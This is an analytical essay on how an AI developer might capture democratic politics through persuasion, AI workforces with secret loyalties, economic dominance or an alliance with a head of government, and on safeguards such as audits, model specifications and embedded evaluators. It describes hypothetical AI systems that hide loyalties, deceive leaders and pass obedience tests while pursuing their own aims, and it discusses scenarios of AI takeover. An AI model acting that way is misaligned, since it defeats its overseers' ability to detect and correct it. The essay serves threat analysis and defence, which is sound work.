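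This suggests that persuasion costs more per vote when someone tries to win millions of votes than it does in an experiment. The first ads reach undecided voters, but later ones reach the same people again or people who will never switch. A richer developer would run into the same limit. Mukunda puts Musk's fortune at $1.11 trillion, so the $486 million he spent is less than 0.05% of it. He could have spent a hundred times as much, but Texans' attention would not have increased in proportion. At a conference in November, he said that he would probably spend less if he could do it again.

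Conversational AI has produced clear effects in controlled experiments, but nobody has shown that it decided an election. Political spending has been tried on an enormous scale in real elections, but its effect is hard to isolate because there was no comparison group and other factors, including the economy and Trump's unpopularity, helped Democrats gain at least 45 House seats in those elections. AI-generated ads combined AI with political spending and had no effect that strategists could see.

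Political spending may have more influence after election day than before it, although the politicians it helps do not always do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. But a donor needs fewer legislators to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block regulation that most voters want. A developer could use such a minority to protect its lead while it builds better systems, but it would need much broader support to govern.

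## Could political success become permanent control?

If a developer's favoured candidate wins the American presidency, voters can replace the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate within two years. Judges whom earlier presidents appointed stay in office for life. The states run the elections, have their own police and can sue the federal government. Changing the constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. Journalists can publish what the president would rather hide, and officials can refuse an illegal order, resign or leak it. Premise 5 is that a developer could overcome all these checks, so that no later election could undo its success.

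### Why the checks usually hold

James Madison, who helped write that constitution, doubted that written rules could restrain power by themselves and called them "parchment barriers". Dean Ball takes up this worry in *These Parchment Barriers*. Ball works at OpenAI, where his team studies how to preserve individual freedom as AI advances, but the essay gives only his own views. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and taxpayers willing to pay for it all. AI could end that dependence, leaving most people with little bargaining power.

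The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes that political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. An officer who joins a coup that the others resist may go to prison, so officers who expect one another to stay loyal usually stay loyal themselves. According to the post, democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and having many separate offices that can block a decision. These defences work because a plotter needs many people to cooperate.

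A small calculation shows how much this need matters. Say an illegal plan requires ten officials, and each is 80% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, or 11%.

If obedient AI systems take over eight of the ten jobs, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real officials watch one another, so both obedience and refusal tend to spread. A plotter might therefore win officials' obedience by changing how they expect their colleagues to act, even if their opinion of the plan stays the same.

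These checks sometimes fail even without AI. Forethought reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Page cites V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are. It counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in 20 years that autocracies were the majority.

Rich, established democracies have a much better record. 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never have coups, and that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. The LessWrong post cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, but adds that Turkey may now be an exception. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, is the kind of country where capture has been rarest. But this record comes from a world in which rulers needed people, so it is less reassuring if AI removes that need.

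### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought's April 2025 report identifies three ways AI could make it easier to seize a state. AI systems could have secret loyalties, a small group could have exclusive access to powerful AI, or an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader could do the work of officials or soldiers who might have refused.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this loyal by default, because many people would examine any system that a government or army planned to use. It gives three examples of how it could happen anyway:

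- In a company, engineers want the AI that replaces senior staff to follow ethical rules. Managers reply that this would hurt productivity and that obeying the law is enough. The AI will then carry out unethical but legal orders, such as building a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems.
- During a military crisis, an army hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.
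- A popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and has it give priority to his instructions. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him continue.

Each of these leaders could honestly want faster work or a stronger army, without planning a coup, and find out later how much power the change had given them.

Forethought is especially worried about loyal AI in bodies that are supposed to check the government, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff for. A tax office that can audit only a few people today could perhaps examine everyone, and then prosecute only those who donate to the opposition. Each case could be legally sound, so a court reviewing them one at a time might see nothing wrong.

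Depending on frightened people also weakens a ruler. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials hide bad news from Xi Jinping and sometimes invent good news. Xi has more power than any Chinese leader since Mao, yet his government increasingly struggles to act without his explicit direction. Honest AI subordinates would cure this weakness, but today's commercial assistants tend to agree with whoever is using them.

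If a president replaced thousands of officials with one company's AI, the AI could be turned against him. It might seem to serve him perfectly while being secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, and he would have dismissed the people who could have refused the chief executive's orders. Forethought warns that a government's tests might come too late, because the secret loyalty could have started in the company's internal systems and passed from each generation to the next. This would be very difficult with current techniques. According to Forethought, developers can already train models to hide their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover.

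Exclusive access to advanced AI matters most in Forethought's story of an executive coup. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the AI's best political, legal and persuasive abilities for himself. His party wins landslides. He spies on the population, takes selected opponents to court and stages a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he has so much influence over public opinion, and faces so few checks, that he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition. Persuasion wins him the elections, but he also needs the surveillance, lawsuits and false emergency to make his victory last.

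In another of Forethought's stories, the persuasion takes a single day. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer only has to believe that the others have accepted the coup, even if nobody approves of it.

### Checks that work too slowly

80,000 Hours suggests that AI progress could be so fast that elections come too rarely to have much influence. Davidson forecasts three years of progress in four months, which is nine times the usual pace. If that pace continued, AI would make 18 years of progress at recent rates during a two-year congressional term, and more than 13 years of progress in the 18 months a lawsuit might take to reach the Supreme Court.

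These figures are probably too high, since the forecast covers only the first four months. Judges can also block a policy within days while they consider it. But a court that found the president's AI workforce illegal after 18 months would have trouble restoring the old civil service, because the staff would have left and the government might no longer know how to work without the AI.

Federalism slows a plotter down, because winning over the federal government does not win over California or Texas. It would give less protection if every state bought its AI from the same company, because AI secretly loyal to the plotter could then be used in every governor's office.

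### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments have selfish reasons to look after people who work, pay taxes and can go on strike. 80,000 Hours argues that these reasons would weaken if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to their citizens.

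Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, but also because institutions cannot function without them. As machines replace people in the economy, culture and government, replacement in each area makes it harder to resist in the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing the law and public opinion. Elections could remain fair but matter less and less. A developer that supplied a country's AI and much of its tax revenue could end up in control without having set out to take it.

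80,000 Hours tells a fictional story that combines this drift with deliberate influence. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government merges all AI development into one project under a council, and Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its rival Paradox, the council's economic models predict a collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments that it is good for the country. By 2035, the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

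A company might also simply become richer than everyone else. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Suppose one reached 1% and then doubled its income every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. To earn 99% of the world's income, it would need n years, where

(1/99) × (2/1.03)ⁿ = 99.

This would take about 14 years. The United States would hold at least three presidential elections in that time, and any of the winners could tax the company, break it up or seize it. Economic dominance on this scale would therefore depend on years of government inaction, and a company able to wait that long would have good reason to spend heavily on securing that inaction.

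### Cause, amplifier or cover

Persuasion plays a different part in each of these routes.

| Route | What gives control | What persuasion does |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | No human has to carry out the orders | Amplifier: wins the election and makes replacing officials look sensible |
| Secret loyalties | Other people's institutions run on the owner's AI | Cover: explains away suspicious advice and discredits critics |
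| Exclusive access to political skill | Opponents cannot match the strategy | Cause of the election victories, and amplifier of later steps |
| Economic dominance | The state needs the company more than its voters | Cover: keeps voters content and regulators patient |
| Loss of public understanding | Opponents cannot see what is happening or organise | Cause, along with secrecy and the speed of change |

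Persuasion is a main cause in only two of the five, and 80,000 Hours thinks the last of these probably would not produce extreme power concentration by itself. It also thinks people may already have good defences against manipulation, and that AI may not be much better than human persuaders. Persuasion could still amplify other ways of gaining power or provide cover for them. A company that needed 14 years of government inaction might get it by making regulation seem slightly less urgent each year, without having to change anyone's vote.

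Someone trying to keep power could also benefit from making people less trusting. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, who expects swarms of AI personas to make people distrust unknown voices on social media. That could help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread. Full-scale swarms are still theoretical. Simon, who doubts that AI will swing elections soon, worries that it could slowly erode trust in institutions. A court ruling restrains a president only if enough people think he has to obey it. Even if distrust makes citizens harder to persuade, it also makes them harder to rally when a president ignores a judge.

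### Could it last?

80,000 Hours gives three reasons an AI-backed regime might last far longer than earlier dictatorships. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler died. And if one regime dominated the whole world, no foreign power could threaten it.

A developer that had captured politics in one country would have none of these protections at first. The country's soldiers, judges and power-station workers would still be human, and other countries would still have armies and AI of their own. Forethought thinks that a successful coup in the country with the best AI could eventually lead to control over the rest of the world, but that would take further steps.

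Premise 5 requires only that voters cannot remove the group, which is much less than permanent world rule. Even so, the group would be vulnerable after its political success until AI had replaced enough people to protect it. It might have to win another election or two with ordinary officials still in place, and persuasion would be most valuable to it then. Once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it would have little reason to persuade people.

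### Who is best placed to do it?

A head of government starts with lawful authority over the army, the police and the civil service, while a developer has to acquire such authority or find a way around it. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) tries to quantify this difference.

The post estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. More than half of this comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, mainly because officials in the company's own government can watch its power grow and act against it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

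These figures are one author's judgements. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers solve alignment. A reader who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that its developers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, would multiply both figures by 0.4 to get about 9% overall and 3% for company leaders acting without a head of government.

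Even the 8% is not an estimate of political capture by persuasion, because it also covers force and economic dominance, and because controlling humanity's future is a much greater achievement than capturing one country's politics. The AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% is for a different outcome, in which a chief executive becomes dictator. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the numbers because it rests on an argument we can check against history.

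The East India Company is a good test of the claim that governments can stop companies. Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of another of his columns, that this British trading company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and took over its land and army.

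The British government did eventually defeat the company, even though the company had more soldiers and many friends in Parliament. But that was 92 years after the company won the right to tax Bengal, where it raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. The government could have stopped the company long before it chose to, which should worry anyone who relies on governments to notice and act.

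Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, particularly after an intelligence explosion. She points out that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This weakens the argument that a government could stop a company. If no other company's AI could defend the government's computers against the leading company's AI, the government would have to ask its opponent for protection. Cotra also notes that the top companies are currently within a few months of one another, so a government could still ask a competitor.

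An alliance between the head of government and the company removes the main obstacle each faces. The head of government gets AI that nobody else has, and the company no longer has to hide from the state or fight it. *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026) argues that large technology companies and populist movements already both dislike regulators and independent courts, though for different reasons.

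Some critics see signs of such an alliance in the United States. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. In December, after a regulator allowed Musk's SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, the former Clinton administration official David Rothkopf warned that Trump was concentrating power in the hands of technology billionaires. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) notes that the regulator's decision does not establish that Musk received improper favours.

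All this is evidence of weak oversight and friendly relations, not of a joint seizure of power. Allies can also fall out, as Trump and Musk did in 2025. While the state still depended on people to run it, the politician would have more power and could have the chief executive arrested. If the company's AI later ran the ministries and the army, the chief executive might be able to dismiss the politician.

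### When the leader is not in charge either

All of these routes assume that the AI obeys someone. Tom Davidson, whom the LessWrong post quotes, has said that an AI-enabled coup closely resembles a takeover by AI itself. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for the small group that controls it (a coup) or for itself (a takeover).

For a long time, outsiders could not tell a leader with loyal AI from one whom disloyal AI was using. Either leader would give excellent speeches, outmanoeuvre opponents and replace human officials with AI. All of this would serve a disloyal AI too, because every official it replaced would be one fewer person who could stop it later. The leader himself might not know whether his AI was loyal. He could test its obedience by overruling it, but a patient disloyal AI would give way on everything that did not matter to it.

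*New 80k problem profile* reports two objections to distinguishing human takeovers from AI takeovers. One is that most takeovers would involve both human and AI ambition and would be hard to classify at the time. The other is that most of the future's value might be lost whoever won. The distinction does matter to a leader who is still deciding whether to attempt a takeover. 80,000 Hours suggests that ambitious people could be deterred by the fear that their AI might turn on them. Solving alignment would remove that fear, so progress against AI takeover can make deliberate capture more tempting.

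### Race, share, nationalise or stop

People who take the fear seriously draw opposite lessons from it.

OpenAI's founders, like Tegmark's fictional Omegas, thought that if someone was going to build this technology, it had better not be the wrong person. On this view, a responsible company or democracy should win the race and use its lead well. The argument has some force for countries, because one of the two routes nonplus considers most likely is an autocracy overtaking the democracies.

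But racing also makes premise 1 more likely to come true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a careless developer gets an exclusive lead, and a 30% chance that it would abuse one, which makes the risk 6%. A careful developer joins, with a one-in-four chance of being the one that gets any exclusive lead and only a 5% chance of abusing it. The average chance of abuse falls to

0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.24,

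and the overall risk to 4.8%. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, however, and raises the chance of an exclusive lead to 30%, the risk climbs to about 7%. With these made-up numbers, joining stops helping once that chance passes 25%.

The 5% figure is also the developer's opinion of itself. OpenAI's founders shared a fear of an AI dictatorship under Hassabis, and within two years of founding the company, two of them feared one under Musk. 80,000 Hours adds that people who expect others to grab power may try to grab it first.

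A better argument for having a single leader is that even a developer without virtue would have less reason to skimp on safety if it had no rivals, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts these benefits but thinks regulation, international cooperation and technical work could reduce the same dangers without giving one group so much power. It also thinks the struggle to become that leader could make everyone more reckless.

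**Sharing access widely** could remove the developer's persuasive advantage, because premise 1 fails if opposition parties, courts and newspapers have AI as good as the developer's. Forethought wants developers to share AI's strategic and general intellectual abilities with the public if possible, and otherwise with many people across the company, its auditors and the branches of government. Hadshar is also keen to give several branches of government access to the best systems, according to Qureshi's summary of their interview. Sharing everything would be dangerous, since the same model might help with hacking or weapons.

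Sharing a model also does not give others the computing power to run it. As the LessWrong post points out, even freely downloadable models need chips and data centres, which a few companies control. A small party with the best model and a hundred chips would still be much weaker than a developer with the same model and a million chips. Wide access therefore protects better against an advantage in quality, such as better arguments, than against an advantage in quantity.

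**Putting the leading projects under government control** would end the danger of a company acting alone, which nonplus puts at 8%. But it would also give the head of government exclusive access to the best AI, and heads of government are involved in most of nonplus's 23%. Forethought's executive coup scenario begins with this step. Forethought therefore advises against merging projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and 80,000 Hours warns that even overseeing companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

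How much nationalisation would help depends on who controlled the project. If the president alone could direct it, nationalisation would give the most useful tool for political capture to the office best placed to use it. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition each had access and could block its use for political ends, a nationalised project might be safer than a private company with one dominant chief executive. But a government would be tempted to skip these safeguards in a crisis.

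A worldwide halt to building superintelligence would prevent anyone from using it to capture politics. It would also prevent a takeover by disloyal AI, so it would work even if we could never tell the two dangers apart. The halt would have to cover more than superintelligence, because AI only as good as the best human politicians and lobbyists might be enough to capture politics if one group had millions of copies. Companies could still use money and their existing products to gain influence.

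A partial halt could make things worse. If the most careful developers stopped and the others went on, the eventual leader would come from the less careful ones, and a halt only in democracies would help an autocracy overtake them. A worldwide halt would need inspectors with access to every large data centre, and a government or international body with the power to shut one down. That body would decide who could build superintelligence and when the ban ended, so companies and heads of government would have strong reasons to try to control it.

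## What could prevent it

Most rules about political AI restrict what customers do with it. Political capture would come from the AI's owners, so a safeguard helps only if they cannot ignore it, rewrite it or exempt themselves.

### The companies' own rules

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

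In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it closely tracks because it concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires that the harm be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

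Political capture could arguably meet all of them except severity. Kastner's scenario describes a path to it, researchers can measure persuasion, nobody had superhuman persuaders in 2021, and control that voters cannot end is hard to undo. But a company could take over a country's politics without killing anyone or shrinking the economy, and OpenAI's definition of severity doesn't include the loss of self-government.

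OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where digital content comes from. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its secondary list of risks to research. The objection is fair, because OpenAI created that list partly for abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously.

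The framework may do more to prevent premise 1, the exclusive lead. OpenAI still tracks AI self-improvement, and its highest threshold is AI that fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Davidson's ninefold acceleration would probably reach that threshold, and OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company's leaders can reject its internal safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

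Developers can also change their safety frameworks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was changing its framework and that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. The leader of a close race would be tempted to cut a safeguard that uses so much computing power.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google later reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The threshold is a check on premise 2, superhuman persuasion, but Google both sets it and judges the results.

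Usage policies are an even weaker safeguard. As of April 2025, OpenAI banned the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban that September but kept its prohibitions on deceptive campaigning and voter targeting. A usage policy is an agreement with customers, so it does not stop a developer's chief executive from using an internal model for politics. A ban could even help him by giving him exclusive access if opposition parties obey it and he doesn't.

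### What the law covers

The European Union comes closest to naming the danger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must consider. This category includes influence over large populations and over important decision-makers, so it applies to both the electoral route and the route through officials.

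Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds companies either way. The main gap is unreleased models. The act regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

A separate EU regulation, in force since October 2025, requires political ads to show who paid for them and restricts the use of personal data to target them. Its definition of advertising can include messages a company produces itself, if they are designed to influence a vote. A slanted assistant might count, but a regulator would have to prove that the slant was deliberate. The regulation also led Google and Meta to stop selling political ads in the EU, so parties there have fewer ways to answer a company that slants its own products.

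Connecticut Public reports that about 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, and that not all require a disclaimer. These laws cover fake pictures and voices, so a chatbot that argues for a candidate in plain text probably wouldn't break any of them.

An older American law may be more useful against a developer that helps a favoured candidate. It bars companies from contributing to candidates for federal office, and a service provided below its normal price can count as a contribution. Secretly giving one campaign an unreleased AI would therefore probably be illegal. The developer could still campaign for the candidate independently, as the AI super PACs did in 2026.

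Illinois added audit requirements for AI developers in 2026. How much they help prevent political capture depends on whether auditors look for hidden loyalties as well as the risk of dangerous accidents.

### Slowing the leader down

The most direct way to make premise 1 false is to prevent the sudden acceleration that would turn a short lead into a huge one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

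Limits on the speed of AI development could prevent political capture even if the leader stayed ahead. If a limit kept AI progress from accelerating, a four-month lead would stay small, and rivals would remain close enough to offer governments and opposition parties a similar system.

The limits would have to bind every serious competitor and cover internal research, where outsiders see least. Amodei's principles are only a proposal, and he has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Slowing everyone equally would tend to keep the leader in front. This supports having someone other than the leader set the limits, rather than having no limits at all.

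A national law could also remove protections by overriding state rules, and American technology companies have an interest in a single federal standard that does this. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would stop states from adding their own rules.

### Rules that bind the AI

A developer can also train its AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Several companies publish model specifications, which describe how their AI should behave. Forethought wants these to require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into another AI system. Such training would weaken premise 4 (the developer's other means of influence), and also premise 5 where lasting control depends on obedient AI officials.

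The rules must also apply inside the company. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive starts with an internal AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. Companies have good reasons to build such models, for instance to learn what a criminal could do with an AI whose safeguards had failed. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful AI, including internal ones, to follow the specification. If a company needs a model without safeguards, Forethought suggests logging its use or requiring several people to approve access.

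A published specification can mislead the public. The company could train its AI on a longer internal version with an instruction to defer to the chief executive, and publish a summary that omits that instruction. The company can also change the rules openly, as xAI did with Grok's instructions in July 2025.

An AI with an honest specification might still miss a political plot, because each step can look like ordinary work. On Monday, a user might ask for a profile of a senator, on Tuesday for a list of local employers the senator listens to, and on Wednesday for a letter from one of those employers. An ordinary lobbyist might make the same requests. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing activity over many sessions, together with information about the user's job, instead of relying on the AI to refuse at the right moment.

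### Searching for secret loyalties

Auditors are more likely to find a secret loyalty if they can see how the developer trained the AI. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Forethought also wants auditors to see the training code and its history, since a sophisticated secret loyalty might require unusual code.

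A clean audit helps only if the company uses the model that the auditors examined. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Several organisations could each keep a copy of the fingerprint and check it against the model in use. This would reveal later tampering, but not whether the original model was honest.

The company can also make a loyalty harder to insert. One team could write the specification, another could turn it into training data, and a third could train the model, with several people reviewing all the code. The AI Futures Project adds that nobody, human or AI, should understand the whole monitoring system. A chief executive would then need more accomplices, any of whom might talk. This protection weakens as AI takes over the teams' work, so Forethought wants people to keep control of the separate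 stages even once AI can do all the work.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would examine its systems.

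As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, the four firms' tasks mostly concern AI that behaves in ways its makers don't want. Apollo Research will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

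An AI secretly loyal to the chief executive is a different problem from one that works against its developer, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. Apollo could truthfully report that a model never worked against its developer even if the model was helping that developer take over a country. Assessors could use the same access to training data to find both problems, but someone has to ask them to look for secret loyalties.

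The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who suspected the chief executive of political meddling might therefore hesitate to contact them.

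OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The terms give Apollo some independence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

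Rival developers could provide another check, since they have the expertise and a motive to find problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. But they tested only publicly released models, and a developer planning to capture politics would keep its best system private.

A determined chief executive could dismiss evaluators or weaken the company's rules. Changing a contract with a government would be harder, because both sides must agree. Governments could therefore make audits a condition of buying a company's AI. Even weak safeguards can help if, as Forethought suspects, many potential usurpers would act only when they had an easy opportunity.

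### More than one supplier

A government that buys AI from several companies can compare their advice and replace a supplier that threatens it. This mainly attacks premises 4 and 5. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of having a hidden political agenda. A ministry that relies on one of them faces a 10% risk. If it acts only when at least two agree, a dishonest majority requires at least two compromised suppliers. If their chances are independent, the probability of that is

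3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Even then, the two might serve different owners and give conflicting advice. But if all three suppliers build their products on the same company's model, the risk is back to 10%. Forethought gives this warning about military AI, and it applies equally to ministries.

This safeguard depends on several developers having good AI. If one developer were far ahead, officials would have to choose between its AI's advice and much worse advice from the others, whose weaker systems might be unable to spot a subtle deception. Governments therefore have a reason to support competing developers before they need them.

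### Sharing access arms more persuaders

If opposition parties, journalists and courts could use the developer's best AI, the developer would lose its monopoly on persuasion. But voters would then face a larger number of skilled persuaders, some of them dishonest.

Suppose an AI moves the winning margin by 3 points for whichever side uses it, and both sides reach the same voters.

| Who has the AI | Net change in the margin | Combined persuasive effort |
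|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's side | 3 points | 3 points |
| Both sides | 0 points | 6 points |
| Both sides, but the rival's version is 80% as good | 0.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Nobody | 0 points | 0 points |

Political capture depends on the net change, so sharing works well against it. The combined effort matters for other harms, such as false claims and the loss of trust in anyone who argues about politics online. The last row looks best but is hard to enforce. Forethought warns that if nobody may use a dangerous capability, the safeguards must be impossible to bypass, because the first person to bypass them would be the only one able to use it.

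Developers already handle hacking with a compromise, in which they release a model that finds security flaws to a small group of vetted customers first, so that defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI did this in November 2026. The company's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as serious, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes.

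This approach is harder to copy in politics. No equivalent of a software patch can protect voters before an election, and a developer that decides which parties are trustworthy enough to use its AI has gained political power. Where strategic abilities are too dangerous to release publicly, Forethought wants representatives of all political parties to have access. This could prevent capture only if someone other than the developer checked that everyone got the same system on the same terms.

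The case for sharing the best AI seems stronger when the threat is political capture. Outsiders can already train small, freely available models to persuade well, so keeping the best AI private would mainly preserve the developer's advantage over everyone else, not shield voters from skilled persuaders. Sharing persuasive ability does not require releasing the same system's knowledge of weapons or hacking, although developers may find it difficult to separate them.

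### Limiting persuasion that works by informing people

Laws against manipulation are easiest to defend when the manipulator lies, but current AI seems to persuade mostly by giving people a lot of information, much of it true.

A rule against false claims would have a limited effect. Even in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied, removing every inaccurate claim would have left about 15 of the 22 claims. In the later contests with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so the AI would probably have kept most of its persuasive effect.

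Limiting the length and speed of AI's political replies would do more, since similar limits removed current AI's lead over coached debaters. But they would also stop a voter from getting a full answer about a tax plan. Someone would also have to decide which questions are political, and a government could use that power against its critics.

American free-speech law makes such limits difficult. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that companies may spend as much as they like on their own political messages, but it upheld rules requiring them to disclose it. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, and a limit on accurate information would be even harder to defend.

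Disclosure is a more promising approach because it does not take information away from anyone. A law could require a company to reveal that it has instructed its assistant to favour a candidate, while still allowing the assistant to do so. This would make it riskier to favour a candidate secretly, but it would not remove the persuasive effect. Warnings weakened the effect of biased search rankings without removing it, and did not help against slanted writing assistants.

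Governments have more freedom to restrict AI that they operate themselves. Forethought recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests and that several bodies oversee its use. A president who used official AI to plan his re-election would then be breaking a rule. This would protect people from persuasion by the state's AI without limiting what private citizens can say or hear, but only if courts and officials could still enforce the rule against the president.

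### Helping voters check

AI can also help people resist political persuasion. Page imagines citizens using AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. In the experiment he describes, AI helped people tell true claims from false ones about as much as ordinary web searches did, so its advantage may be convenience rather than accuracy.

Convenient checking matters a great deal when the persuader is an AI. In the contests with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A reader who spent two minutes checking each claim would need more than an hour, while a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A second AI could check them almost at once. Page also expects politicians to make fewer dubious claims if they know voters can check them immediately, although the experiment did not test that.

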